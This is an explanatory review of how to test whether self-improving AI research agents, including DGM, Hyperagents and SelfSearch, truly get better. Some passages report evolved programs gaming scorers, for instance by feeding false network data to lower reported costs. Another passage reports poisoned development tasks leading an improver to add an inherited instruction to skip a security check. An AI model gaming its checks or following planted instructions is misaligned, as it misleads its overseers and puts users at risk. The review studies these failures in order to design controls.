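An agent can get better without any change to its improver. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent optimises code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model, and a second agent rewrites the first one's code. In eight days, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The first agent's score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, and it also beat the version it started from on four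 benchmarks that the loop never used. The second agent, which produced all of these gains, was the same human-engineered program throughout.

With a fixed improver, the easy edits eventually run out and progress slows. Srikanth and colleagues hypothesise that returns can accelerate only if the loop discovers agents that are better at running it than the agent that discovered them.

### Why one run can't settle the question

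Suppose the invented team's loop gains little in its early rounds and a lot in its later ones. The improver may have become better, or the solver, which also changed, may have become easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two starting agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If a run applies an earlier improver to A and a later one to B, it shows these two results and leaves the other two cells blank:

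| | Applied to A | Applied to B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 | not observed |
| Later improver | not observed | 0.8 |

The later improver appears to be better by 0.7, although both are equally good. The same two observations would also occur if the whole difference came from the improver, with the earlier one gaining 0.1 from either agent and the later one gaining 0.8 from either.

Two agents with the same score can differ greatly in how easy they are to improve. Agent A may fail because the tasks are too hard for its model, while agent B solves most of them but prints its answers in a format that the grader rejects. One line of code would fix B, so a large gain in its score would not show that the improver got better. Conversely, gains can shrink as a solver approaches its ceiling, even while the improver is getting better.

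Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *s* be the state of the solver and *I* an improver. *K*(· | *s*, *I*) is the probability distribution of one round's outcome, meaning the next solver state and the gain on an independent evaluation, and *g*(*s*, *I*) is the expected gain for a fixed budget. The improver has got better at state *s* if

*g*(*s*, later improver) > *g*(*s*, earlier improver)

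The proof makes two assumptions. First, any improver can be combined with any solver, so that *g* has a meaning even for pairs that never occurred together. Second, the solver's state, including whatever part of the run's history matters, completely determines the improver. In symbols, *I* = φ(*s*). Whenever the run reaches state *s*, it therefore uses the improver φ(*s*) and no other, and its data depend only on *K*(· | *s*, φ(*s*)). Now imagine a world in which the choice of improver makes no difference at all:

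*K̃*(· | *s*, *I*) = *K*(· | *s*, φ(*s*)) for every improver *I*

This world would produce the same data, so no analysis can tell the two apart. The difference *g*(*s*, *I*′) − *g*(*s*, φ(*s*)) for any other improver *I*′ is therefore "not identified". Longer runs, more runs, and runs from other seed agents don't help as long as they all follow the same rule, because they only fill in the diagonal of the table.

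The second assumption is rarely exactly true. Two runs can reach the same solver with different improvers by chance, and comparing those runs would give some information. But the assumption is nearly true for loops that change their improver only through their own accepted edits. To learn more, an experimenter has to fill in the blank cells by combining improvers and solvers that did not occur together.

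### Freezing the improver

The most common experiment of this kind is the frozen-improver run:

1. Save a copy of the improver before the loop starts. In an agent that edits its own code, this means saving the whole agent.
2. Run the loop normally, so that accepted edits can change the improver.
3. Run the loop again from the same seed agent with the same tasks and budget, but have the saved copy write every edit. The solver's edits still accumulate.
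4. Score both final agents on held-out tasks, and repeat the whole procedure several times.

The difference between the two scores shows how much it helped to let the improver change over a full run. If the difference is close to zero, those changes did not matter much in practice.

The evolving run can win even if the later improver is no better than the first. If ten improvers are equally good but overlook different problems, a run that moves from one to the next would find more useful edits than a run that uses only one. An early change to the improver might also send the search toward solvers that are easy to improve, and from then on the saved copy would have done just as well. The two runs visit different solvers, so they don't compare the two improvers on the same solver.

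Researchers have run this comparison on at least three systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested DGM, a coding agent that edits itself. *Hyperagents* extends DGM to DGM-H, in which the instructions and code that produce the edits can also be edited. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) let agents revise themselves without seeing any benchmark tasks or scores. All scores in the table are out of 100.

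| System and test | Seed agent | Frozen improver | Evolving improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| DGM, Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| DGM-H, predicting paper acceptance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| DGM-H, designing rewards for a robot | 6.0 | 21.3 | 37.2 |
| SelfSearch with GPT models, SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek models, SWE-bench Verified | 81.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 |

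The evolving improver finished ahead in every row, but the size of its lead and the strength of the evidence differ a lot.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

DGM keeps an archive of coding agents. In each of 80 iterations, it samples one at random, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants, and that agent edits a copy of its own code. In the frozen version, the seed agent does all the editing. Full DGM gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on Polyglot, while the frozen version gained 19 and 14. Freezing the improver therefore reduced the gains by 11 and 10 points, but more than half of the gain on each benchmark did not need a changing improver.

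Only part of the improver could change. OpenAI's o1 read the logs of failed tasks, chose what to improve and wrote the proposal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) then carried it out using the agent's current harness. Claude also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The o1 step never evolved, so the extra points reflect a better harness for writing edits, not better diagnosis. This is plausible because the seed agent could change a file only by overwriting the whole file, while later agents could replace a single passage.

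The share of new agents that worked supports the same explanation. A new agent joined the archive only if it ran and could still edit code. About 41 of 80 (51.3%) did in the full system, compared with about 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the frozen version. The larger pool gave the full system more chances at a lucky high score, but picking the best of 41 noisy scores instead of 26 adds only about 0.2 standard deviations, a point or two at most, which can't explain a 10-point lead.

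However, a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a frozen run about $10,000, so the frozen version could have run for more than twice as many iterations for the same money. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the frozen version's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that a longer run would not have closed the gap, but they compared the two at equal iterations.

The 50% and 39% are also development scores. The best agent from the full system scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best agent from the frozen run would also need to be scored on the full benchmark for a fair comparison. Variation between runs is less of a worry on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the frozen version scored 28.0%.

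An evolving improver was not enough by itself. When DGM always edited its highest-scoring agent instead of choosing more widely from the archive, it reached 39.7% and 30.0%, about the same as with a frozen improver. Without an archive, it reached 23.0% and 14.0%, although the improver could still change. Perhaps a self-editing agent needs other branches to return to when it damages its own ability to edit.

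### Hyperagents and the one-sentence improver

DGM-H starts with a very simple improver, which receives the location of past results, the number of iterations left, and a prompt asking it to modify any part of the code base. The frozen version keeps that improver for all 100 iterations. *Hyperagents* reports medians over five runs on test tasks. For predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median was 0 for the frozen version (95% interval 0 to 13.0) and 71.0 for the full system (95% interval 59.0 to 75.0).

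Most of the 71-point gap could come from formatting. The seed agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required form, while guessing randomly between "accept" and "reject" would score about 50. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that part of the early improvement was learning the task's interface. The frozen improver failed to get past this obstacle in most runs, even with 100 iterations and access to the results. This shows that the first improver was poor, but not that an evolved improver would beat a competent one.

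DGM scored 59.0 on papers and 34.8 on robot rewards after people adapted its fixed instructions to these two new kinds of task. DGM-H did better on both, but neither difference was statistically significant. DGM-H's evolved improver seems to have done about as well as one that people adapted by hand, which is useful when nobody has time to adapt one.

The robot task is the better of the two tests because its seed agent sometimes produced a working answer. On that task, the frozen version achieved about half the full system's gain.

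### SelfSearch

SelfSearch doesn't use scores to select agents, so lucky scores can't influence the search. An agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, commands, errors and code changes, and revises its own code. The revised agent does the next session. Two lines of agents develop in parallel for ten generations and read each other's records. One is told to look for missing capabilities, and the other for better ways to change course when a plan fails. Either GPT-5.6 Sol edits an agent that runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, or DeepSeek V4 Pro edits one that runs on V4 Flash.

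Yang and colleagues ran two ablations and scored the final agents on 120 tasks. One ablation froze the improver but let it read the records. The other let the improver evolve without the records.

| | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | GPT mean | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive | DeepSeek mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| No records | 75.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
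| Frozen improver | 73.3 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Full SelfSearch | 77.5 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Freezing the improver lowered the mean by 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. Removing the records lowered it by 2.1 and 2.9 points. The GPT adaptive line of agents did slightly better with a frozen improver.

These effects are small. Each mean covers 240 attempts, so 1.7 points is four attempts and 2.9 points is seven. The margin of error on these differences could be as large as 6 to 8 points, and each condition had only one search per pair of models. Yang and colleagues say only that the ablations suggest both the records and the evolving improver contribute, and they call for tests of how consistently the gains appear across independent searches.

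The history of the agents' tools provides a different kind of evidence. In the sixth generation, one GPT agent built a reader for the long records of past sessions. A generation later, its successor used the reader to study the other line's work before copying a search tool from that line. The GPT agents never used the reader on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. They used it only for self-improvement, so the improver clearly gained something that the solver didn't need. However, the solver's benchmark scores can't directly show whether the reader made the edits any better.

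### A flexible procedure against a fixed one

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a related comparison for a system that improves a model by scheduling and combining different kinds of improvement step. With a fixed budget and no outside teacher, the resulting model scored 3.6 points higher on a sealed test than the model from the strongest fixed pipeline. This is evidence that a flexible procedure can beat a rigid one, but it doesn't show that the procedure got better with use, because it could have been just as flexible from the start. Testing whether the scheduler improved would require running an earlier and a later version of it from the same starting model.

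### The swap test

A swap test makes that comparison directly. The invented team could run one like this:

1. Save the improver from before the first round and the one from after the last round, each with its prompts, tools and control code. Run both on the same model at the same reasoning setting.
2. Choose a starting agent and make identical copies of it.
3. Have each improver work on its own copy with the same budget. Neither improver may change during the test, since otherwise the comparison would include its successors.
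4. Repeat each of these runs several times.
5. Score the resulting agents on held-out tasks and compare the average gains.

Identical copies are essential. Two agents with equal scores are not good enough, as the example of A and B shows.

Whether the improver got better can depend on which agent it starts from. For example, the later improver might be much better than the earlier one at improving the seed agent but hardly better at improving the evolved agent. The team should therefore choose the starting agent before seeing any results.

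| Starting agent | Score at the start | After the earlier improver | After the later improver | Advantage of the later improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 40% | 48% | 54% | 6 |
| Evolved agent | 54% | 56% | 57% | 1 |

The average advantage is 3.5 points, but the second row is more relevant to whether the loop can keep going. Adding a third starting agent that is new to both improvers would help. To show that gains compound, the team would have to repeat the test with improvers from several points in the run and find that the advantage grows.

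Swap tests are expensive because every data point is a complete improvement run. That is presumably the main reason why few papers include one.

### An early example

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built something close to a swap test into the loop itself. In STOP, the improver is a short program that calls a language model to improve other programs. Each round applies the current improver to its own code:

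*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by the quality of the programs it produces on other tasks. The loop therefore selects improvers for their ability to improve programs. DGM instead selects agents for their ability to solve coding tasks, on the assumption that good coders also make good improvers.

With GPT-4, the later improvers produced better results on average than the first one, but this was not true with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The procedure was the same for all three models, so this kind of loop can make an improver better or worse depending on the model that runs it. These models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how capable a model must be for the loop to help today.

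Because STOP selects improvers by *û*, their scores on it are development scores, and measuring the real difference requires new task instances. Zelikman and colleagues also found that substantial improvements became rarer when they gave the model an English description of the scoring function instead of its source code. Some of the improver's success may therefore depend on seeing exactly how its work will be scored, which is not possible in many real tasks.

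### A tie in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They took AIDE₄₇, the best agent after the first 50 steps of their main run, and used it as the starting agent in two sets of three 50-step runs. The improver was AIDE₄₇ in one set and, in the other, the human-engineered agent that had been the improver in the main run.

The runs with the discovered improver ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those with the human-engineered improver at 0.782. The discovered improver reached its final level after roughly 20 steps, and the human-engineered one after roughly 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and claim only that the discovered agent showed no obvious loss of ability in its new role.

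Their caution is justified, because three runs on each side can give only weak evidence. If the two improvers were equally good, all three runs with the discovered one would still beat all three runs with the other by chance one time in 20. The grades are also development scores, so only a test on held-out benchmarks would show whether the final agents were really equal.

The selection tasks may also leave too little room to show a difference. The main run finished at 0.778, so all three figures are within 0.004 of each other. If 0.78 is close to the highest grade these agents can reach, a better improver could only get there sooner. Speed would then be more informative than the final grade, and the 20-step advantage would be worth testing with more runs.

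A larger problem is that the test compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-engineered agent, which engineers had developed over two years, and not with AIDE₀, the simplified research agent from which AIDE₄₇ descends. The test therefore doesn't show whether the loop made AIDE₀ a better improver. The tie could mean that 47 steps turned a poor improver into one as good as the human-engineered agent, or that AIDE₀ would have reached 0.78 as well. Three more runs with AIDE₀ as the improver would help distinguish these explanations. Each would take about four days at the main run's pace.

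### The Hyperagents transfer experiment

*Hyperagents* provides the strongest published evidence among these systems that the improver itself got better. After DGM-H had evolved on paper review and robot reward design, *Hyperagents* tested its agents as improvers on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver stayed fixed and had 50 iterations to produce a better grading agent. The imp@50 metric is the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best agent produced, as selected on separate validation tasks.

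The initial improver's median gain over five runs was 0. The evolved agents gained 0.630, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human graders. Agents from the human-adapted version of DGM gained nothing when transferred in the same way.

In this headline comparison, each evolved agent kept its own solver, so the starting agents differed as well as the improvers, and the comparison is not a strict swap test. All the starting agents scored about zero on mathematics grading, but some may still have been easier to improve than others. For example, an agent that had learned to review papers might already have contained code useful for grading proofs.

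The latest version of the paper answers this objection with an ablation that moves the two parts separately.

| Improver | Starting solver | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows have the same starting solver and number of iterations and differ only in the improver, so comparing them is effectively a swap test. The later improver does better by 0.62. The second row shows why the control was needed. The evolved solver also started at zero, but the interval for its gain reaches 0.560, so the initial improver apparently produced a large gain in at least one run.

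One objection is that the 0.62 combines fixing the output format with learning to grade, because the initial solver scored zero for answers in the wrong format. Paper review had posed the same problem, so an improver could have learned there to check the output format first. That would be a real but narrow improvement in the improver. Another objection is that the two sides had equal numbers of iterations but may not have used equal numbers of tokens, since an improver that keeps and consults records may use more in each iteration.

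From each earlier run, the experimenters transferred the agent whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to gains many generations later. They chose it by its results on the old tasks, so lucky mathematics scores can't have influenced the choice. But the result applies only to the agent selected from each run, and a typical late improver might do worse.

One could argue in defense of DGM-H that a good improver should notice an unreadable answer, and that the initial improver failed to do so in most runs despite 50 attempts and full access to the results. A second argument is that a loop's user would also pick the best improver available. Both arguments are reasonable, and they support the claim that DGM-H can turn a very poor improver into an adequate one. The evidence for improvement beyond that point is thinner.

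In another *Hyperagents* experiment, the improvers could keep evolving for 200 iterations. Runs that began with transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that began with the initial agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred agents had a head start, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. Even the score of 0.640 was barely above the 0.630 that a transferred improver had reached in 50 iterations without changing. *Hyperagents* says that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

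A starting agent that is harder to improve would make a better test. In another run, a transferred improver started with ProofAutoGrader, a grading agent designed by people, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Running the initial improver on ProofAutoGrader for the same 200 iterations would remove the formatting problem and show whether the evolved improver has an advantage once the easy repairs are done.

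### A better procedure or a longer set of notes

Even a strict swap test leaves one ambiguity. An improver that has worked through 99 edits may have kept notes on them. Given the seed agent again, it can look up that a test-running tool raised the score by 6 points and add one right away. It will beat the earlier improver, but only because its notes record which edits worked.

A frozen-knowledge control separates the two. The experimenter gives the later improver only the notes that existed at the start, which usually means none, and in another run gives the earlier improver all of the later one's notes. Together with the two original runs, this makes four combinations. The gains here are invented:

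| | No notes | Accumulated notes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier procedure | 5 points | 10 points |
| Later procedure | 6 points | 12 points |

A plain swap test would compare 5 with 12 and show a 7-point advantage. The notes alone add 5 points, and the later procedure alone adds 1. The remaining point appears only when the later procedure has the notes, perhaps because it is better at searching them.

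The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to keep improving the same agent on the same tasks, since remembered answers work just as well there. It matters for predicting how the improver will do with other agents or tasks, because a better way of diagnosing failures might help anywhere, while notes about one benchmark are of little use on another.

DGM-H evolved both procedures and notes. As part of a procedure, one of its improvers wrote code that records every version's score and calculates whether recent versions are getting better. Another component stored notes, such as that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 had a better balance. These notes would be almost no help to an improver working on mathematics grading, so moving to a new subject partly serves as a frozen-knowledge control. The control is only partial because a note such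 as "check the output format first" applies to both subjects. A simple addition would be to erase every stored note before the move and repeat the test.

What an improver has learned can't always be separated from its procedure, because the improver may write it into its own prompt or code, where erasing it would damage the procedure. The earlier improver may also be unable to read the later one's notes, but the experimenter can then paste them into the earlier improver's prompt as plain text.

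Among the experiments above, the no-record ablation in SelfSearch comes closest to this control. With DeepSeek, the frozen improver with records and the evolving improver without them each ended 2.1 points above the seed agent, while the full system ended 5.0 points above it. These results don't show how much the records and the evolving improver each contributed, because there was no run with a frozen improver and no records. If that run also gained 2.1 points, neither the records nor the evolving improver would have helped alone, and the full system's extra 2.9 points would have required both. The ablation also removed the records from the whole search, so the improvers that evolved without them had different experience from the start. Taking the records away from a finished improver would better isolate the effect of its procedure.

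Notes can also do harm. *MetaRSI / RSI2* argues that a system's description of itself goes out of date when the system changes. An improver that trusts a note about a tool it has since rewritten may waste edits or undo a repair. A later improver could then do better with its notes erased.

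## Which combination of controls would be convincing?

A swap test requires several complete improvement runs, and a team that only claims to have built a better coding agent doesn't need one. Chen and colleagues distinguish claims about the product (the final agent) from claims about the process that produced it, and they ask for evidence only for the claims a study makes. The table applies this idea to five claims. Its last column lists a rival explanation that the team can't rule out without the control.

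| Claim | Controls | What could still explain the result without the control |
|---|---|---|
| The evolved agent is better than its seed | Held-out tasks | Lucky scores, or edits that fit only the development tasks |
| | An independent grader | A flaw or bias in the development grader |
| | Equal compute per task | Longer or repeated attempts |
| The loop caused the gain | All of the above, plus independent sampling by the same model at the same total cost | The model could have written an equally good harness without feedback |
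| The gain needed no outside help | All of the above, plus one model in every role | Advice from a stronger model |
| | No access to outside harnesses, and a log of human repairs | Copied designs, or engineers who fixed the agent during the run |
| The gain is repeatable | The controls for whichever gain the team claims, in several full-loop reruns | One lucky search |
| The improver got better | A repeated swap test, scored on held-out tasks | The later improver had an easier agent to work on |
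| | The same test with the later improver's notes erased | It remembered which edits had worked |

The last claim doesn't depend on the others, because a later improver can be better than an earlier one even in a run whose scores never rose.

### Controls for a better agent

A gain that holds up on new tasks can still be an artifact. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a harness search around a small model tuned for research on aging. The search found a better configuration, and the gain appeared again on a second set of questions. Audits then found that the software had included the correct answer in the conversation it sent to the model on every call, so repeating the test couldn't reveal the problem. The audits also found that the starting configuration gave no readable answer to any of the 556 questions in a corrected re-evaluation, so almost any change would have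 looked like an improvement.

Xu and Chen planted known defects in evaluation software, one at a time. Repeating the test with the same software reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. An independent grader should therefore run on separately written code.

Repeated runs can likewise fail to reveal flaws in a scoring program. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that three of its five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. One scorer calculated the cost of a data-transfer plan from network data submitted by the program it was scoring, so some plans appeared to cost a fraction of their true price. Running those programs again gave the same false prices, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

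If held-out tasks contain the same shortcut as the development tasks, the team can repair the grader and rescore the finished agents. This shows how much of the gain depended on the shortcut, but not whether the loop would have found real improvements without it. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reran evolution with repaired evaluations from the start. On two benchmarks, the large gains did not return.

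Comparing the agent with a trivial baseline takes almost no extra work. In another of Xu and Chen's experiments, harness searches raised Qwen3-14B's score on one benchmark from 20.3% to about 54%. A baseline that gave the same answer to every question scored 53.9%, so despite the large gain, the resulting harnesses were no better than that baseline.

"Better" also means better only at what the grader measures. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by other researchers on the Hyperagents system. Poisoned development tasks led the system's improver to add a lasting instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. A grader that only ran the code's functional tests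 could have given those agents full marks.

### Controls for claims about the loop

An evolved agent can pass all these tests even if the loop contributed nothing. Comparing the loop with independent sampling tests for this, but the result can depend on how the experimenter matches the budgets. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies* matched them by tokens and removed programs that exploited the scorers. Evolution's advantage was then 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It was 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. These were searches for programs, so the percentages may not carry over to agents, but they show that a loop's advantage over sampling can be large on one problem and small on most others.

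The minimal set leaves out shuffled traces and placebo edits because they show which part of the loop helped, and a team can claim that the loop as a whole caused the gain without knowing that. It also leaves out the no-op loop because held-out tasks already remove the average effect of choosing lucky scores. Chen and colleagues agree that, even without a null control, a protected final test can show that the product is better.

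A team that claims its agent had no outside help needs to say what counts as outside. The designer's code, the tasks and the grader all come from people, and no ablation removes all of them. A team can reasonably claim that no stronger model, external harness or human repair contributed during the run. It should state separately what information the grader gave the improver.

Repeatability also needs a precise definition. Chen and colleagues ask studies to state whether they are estimating the average gain over many runs or the chance that a run gains anything. If a loop is as likely to make an agent worse as better, two runs would both show a gain 25% of the time, while five runs would all show one only about 3% of the time.

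Each rerun also needs a comparison run without the loop. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), one run with evolution switched off rose by 15 points although nothing in its harness had changed. Some evolving runs gained 17.5 points, which would have looked impressive without that comparison. When the paper subtracted the change in the matching run without evolution, two of the evolving runs were 7.5 and 12.5 points behind.

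To test whether an agent has become a better improver, Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, a form of swap test. They account for total cost separately. If the later improver gains 2 points more than the earlier one for the same money, it is a better improver, but creating it may have cost more than those 2 points are worth.

### One experiment for all five claims

The invented team can test all five claims in one experiment. In this version of the example, its agent again rose from 40% to 55% on the development tasks. Every arm starts from the same seed agent. Except in the stronger-improver arm, every role uses the same version of one model at the same reasoning setting. Each search run has a budget of $1,980, enough for 99 informed edits and their scores.

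| Arm | What each run does | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | Attempts the tasks without any search | 40% |
| Independent sampling | The model writes 188 complete harnesses without seeing traces or scores, and the team keeps the best on the development tasks | 44% |
| Frozen improver | The first version of the improver writes every edit | 46% |
| Full loop | The improver can also change | 47% |
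| Stronger improver | A more capable model edits the agent and can afford fewer edits | 50% |
| Expert | A different engineer each time gets ten hours and 48 evaluations | 48% |

The team runs each of the five searches 20 times, then scores the final agents on 800 held-out tasks from a different source, with the same token limit per task. The agents take the tasks in mixed order over the same few days. People who had no part in the development tests write the hidden tests that grade the solutions. Reviewers inspect a random sample of passing solutions without knowing which arm produced them.

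Another arm tests whether the improver itself got better. The team takes the improver from the end of each full-loop run, erases its notes, holds it fixed, and applies it to the seed agent with another $1,980. The frozen-improver arm already applies the first improver to the seed, so it serves as the comparison. If the later improver raised the seed agent's score to 49%, for example, it would be 3 points better than the first at improving this seed. Testing whether it is also better at improving other agents would require a second starting agent.

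Each difference between arms supports a separate conclusion. The last column gives the number of task runs per arm needed to detect the difference under simple assumptions.

| Comparison | Difference in points | What it supports | Task runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop − seed | 7 | The evolved agent is better than the seed | 780 |
| Sampling − seed | 4 | The same money improves the agent without a loop | 2,400 |
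| Full loop − sampling | 3 | The loop caused a gain | 4,300 |
| Frozen improver − sampling | 2 | A loop with a fixed improver beats independent harnesses | 9,700 |
| Full loop − frozen improver | 1 | Letting the improver change helped over the whole run | 39,000 |
| Stronger improver − full loop | 3 | A stronger improver adds help from outside | 4,400 |
| Expert − full loop | 1 | An expert does slightly better for the same money | 39,000 |

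The self-generated gain *G* is the 3-point difference between the full loop and sampling. The calculation doesn't use the scores of the stronger improver or the expert.

The team needs the swap test to show that the improver got better. The 1-point advantage over the frozen improver wouldn't show this, even if the team could measure it exactly.

### Why three points need thousands of task runs

The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the two arms attempt separate tasks and each result is independent, the number of task runs per arm is

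*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For the full loop and sampling,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300

The difference appears squared in the denominator, so detecting 1 point takes about nine times as many task runs as detecting 3.

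Pairing lowers the number. If both agents attempt the same tasks and *d* is the share on which their results differ, the number of shared tasks is

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If the agents' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 50% of tasks (*d*), and the team would still need 4,300 tasks. If they differ on 24%, the team needs about 2,100.

Real studies often have far fewer. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, scored a coding agent with and without evolved guidance, three times on each of 113 tasks. The score rose from 73.2% to 76.4%, but the paired 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points. A second agent gained 5.6 points on 89 tasks, with an interval from −1.1 to 12.4. In the first comparison, 13.0% of the paired attempts succeeded only with the guidance and 9.7% succeeded only without it, so the results differed on 22.7%. By the formula,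 reliably detecting a gain of 3.2 points would take about 1,700 pairs, five times the 339 used. Without pairing, it would take about 2,900 task runs per arm.

These calculations treat each evolved agent as given. A claim about the loop in general also has to allow for variation between full-loop reruns. In a paired experiment,

squared standard error = 2τ²/*R* + δ²/*n* + 2*w*/(*Rn*)

where *R* is the number of reruns per arm and *n* the number of tasks. The first term covers variation between reruns, with τ as the standard deviation of the agents' true scores. The second arises because the loop's advantage differs from task to task, with a standard deviation of δ. The third covers randomness within attempts, with *w* as the average variance of a single attempt.

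Suppose τ is 2 points, δ is 20 points and *w* is 1,000 squared points. Three reruns of the Darwin Gödel Machine had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the first assumption is plausible. With 800 held-out tasks, the chance of detecting the 3-point difference is

| Reruns per arm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 84% |

The true chances are slightly lower, because the team also has to estimate how much the reruns vary. With a single run per arm, the chance would stay below about 18% no matter how many tasks the team used. Even unlimited reruns would give only a 56% chance with 200 held-out tasks, unless the team limited its claim to those tasks.

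### Fixing the analysis in advance

The six arms in the table of scores allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If none of the arms truly differed, a 5% test would still find 0.75 significant differences on average, and a team that chose its headline afterwards could report one of them. It can avoid this by preregistering the study, which means publishing a dated analysis plan before anyone sees a held-out result. The invented team's plan would specify:

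- The main comparison, which is the full loop against sampling, and the order in which the team will test the others.
- The number of reruns, the held-out tasks and the limit on tokens.
- Which version of the agent counts as final.
- What happens to crashed runs and to agents that cheat.
- What size of difference would matter in practice.

The choice of the final version is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues cite RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for improvement loops, where 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one. If a team scored both the last and the best version on held-out tasks and reported the higher number, it would reintroduce the selection bias those tasks were meant to remove.

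Xu and Chen preregistered all four of their studies and reported every main result and every deviation from the plans. In the fourth, they ran five searches per condition to test how the balance of answers in the development set affects a harness search. They had planned to record hashes (digital fingerprints) of the exact inputs before the main experiment began, but did not. They therefore labelled all of that study's results as descriptive, so none counts as a confirmed prediction. The data were the same as before, but readers cannot verify that the inputs stayed fixed.

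Preregistration doesn't correct a faulty grader or stop a team from tuning its loop to one model before writing the plan. Xu and Chen mention a stricter approach by other researchers, who confirmed their result on the first eligible model released after they had written their plan. An experiment can also be hard to plan when nobody knows how much the loop varies, so a small pilot on development tasks should come first.

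### What published studies report

Current practice is far from such an experiment, as the October 2026 census by Chen and colleagues shows. They searched arXiv titles and abstracts up to 17 October for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, and found 173 records. Of these, 114 described a working improvement loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement. In 90 of those 114, the authors called their own system recursively self-improving.

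An AI assistant read each paper, proposed codes for 30 items, and noted where the evidence for each code was. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's codes. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, sided with the person in 174 cases and with the assistant in three. The assistant's proposed codes matched the final codes 81% of the time.

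Chen and colleagues clarified their rules after seeing the disagreements and had the assistant recode the affected items. They used the settled human codes for the sample, but nobody individually checked most of the other papers' codes. One sampled paper later proved ineligible, so the table compares the 90 studies with the remaining 29 sampled papers.

| Evidence reported | 90 studies | Human-checked sample of 29 | 95% interval for the sample |
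|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks never used for any selection | 60% | 41% | 26–59% |
| Budget-matched comparator | 37% | 34% | 20–53% |
| Two or more full-loop reruns, scored beyond the development tasks | 22% | 14% | 5–31% |
| Null control | 19% | 28% | 15–46% |

The two columns are not entirely comparable, since seven of the 29 sampled studies did not call their own system recursively self-improving. The 60% figure for untouched tasks is probably too high, because the assistant tended to give papers too much credit for separating their tests from selection. It found such tasks in 64% of the eligible studies outside the sample, compared with 41% in the human-checked sample. The differences for comparators and reruns are small enough to be chance, and most studies in both columns appear to omit these controls.

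Only six of the 90 studies reported a budget-matched comparator, scored reruns of the full loop, and independent scores from several rounds together. 73% ran the loop once or did not report how many times they ran it.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed to have a better improver, among other claims. A separate human coder found that 23 of them reported some related comparison, and the proposed system did better in 22 of those. But only four ran a strict swap test, with identical starting agents and equal budgets. Three more used identical starting agents without stating that the budgets matched, seven compared an evolving improver with a frozen one, and nine made some other comparison. *MetaRSI / RSI2* ran one of the four strict tests, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points to a released system and the original added 4.9. This result is evidence of a better improver, which the paper's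 test against a fixed pipeline could not provide.

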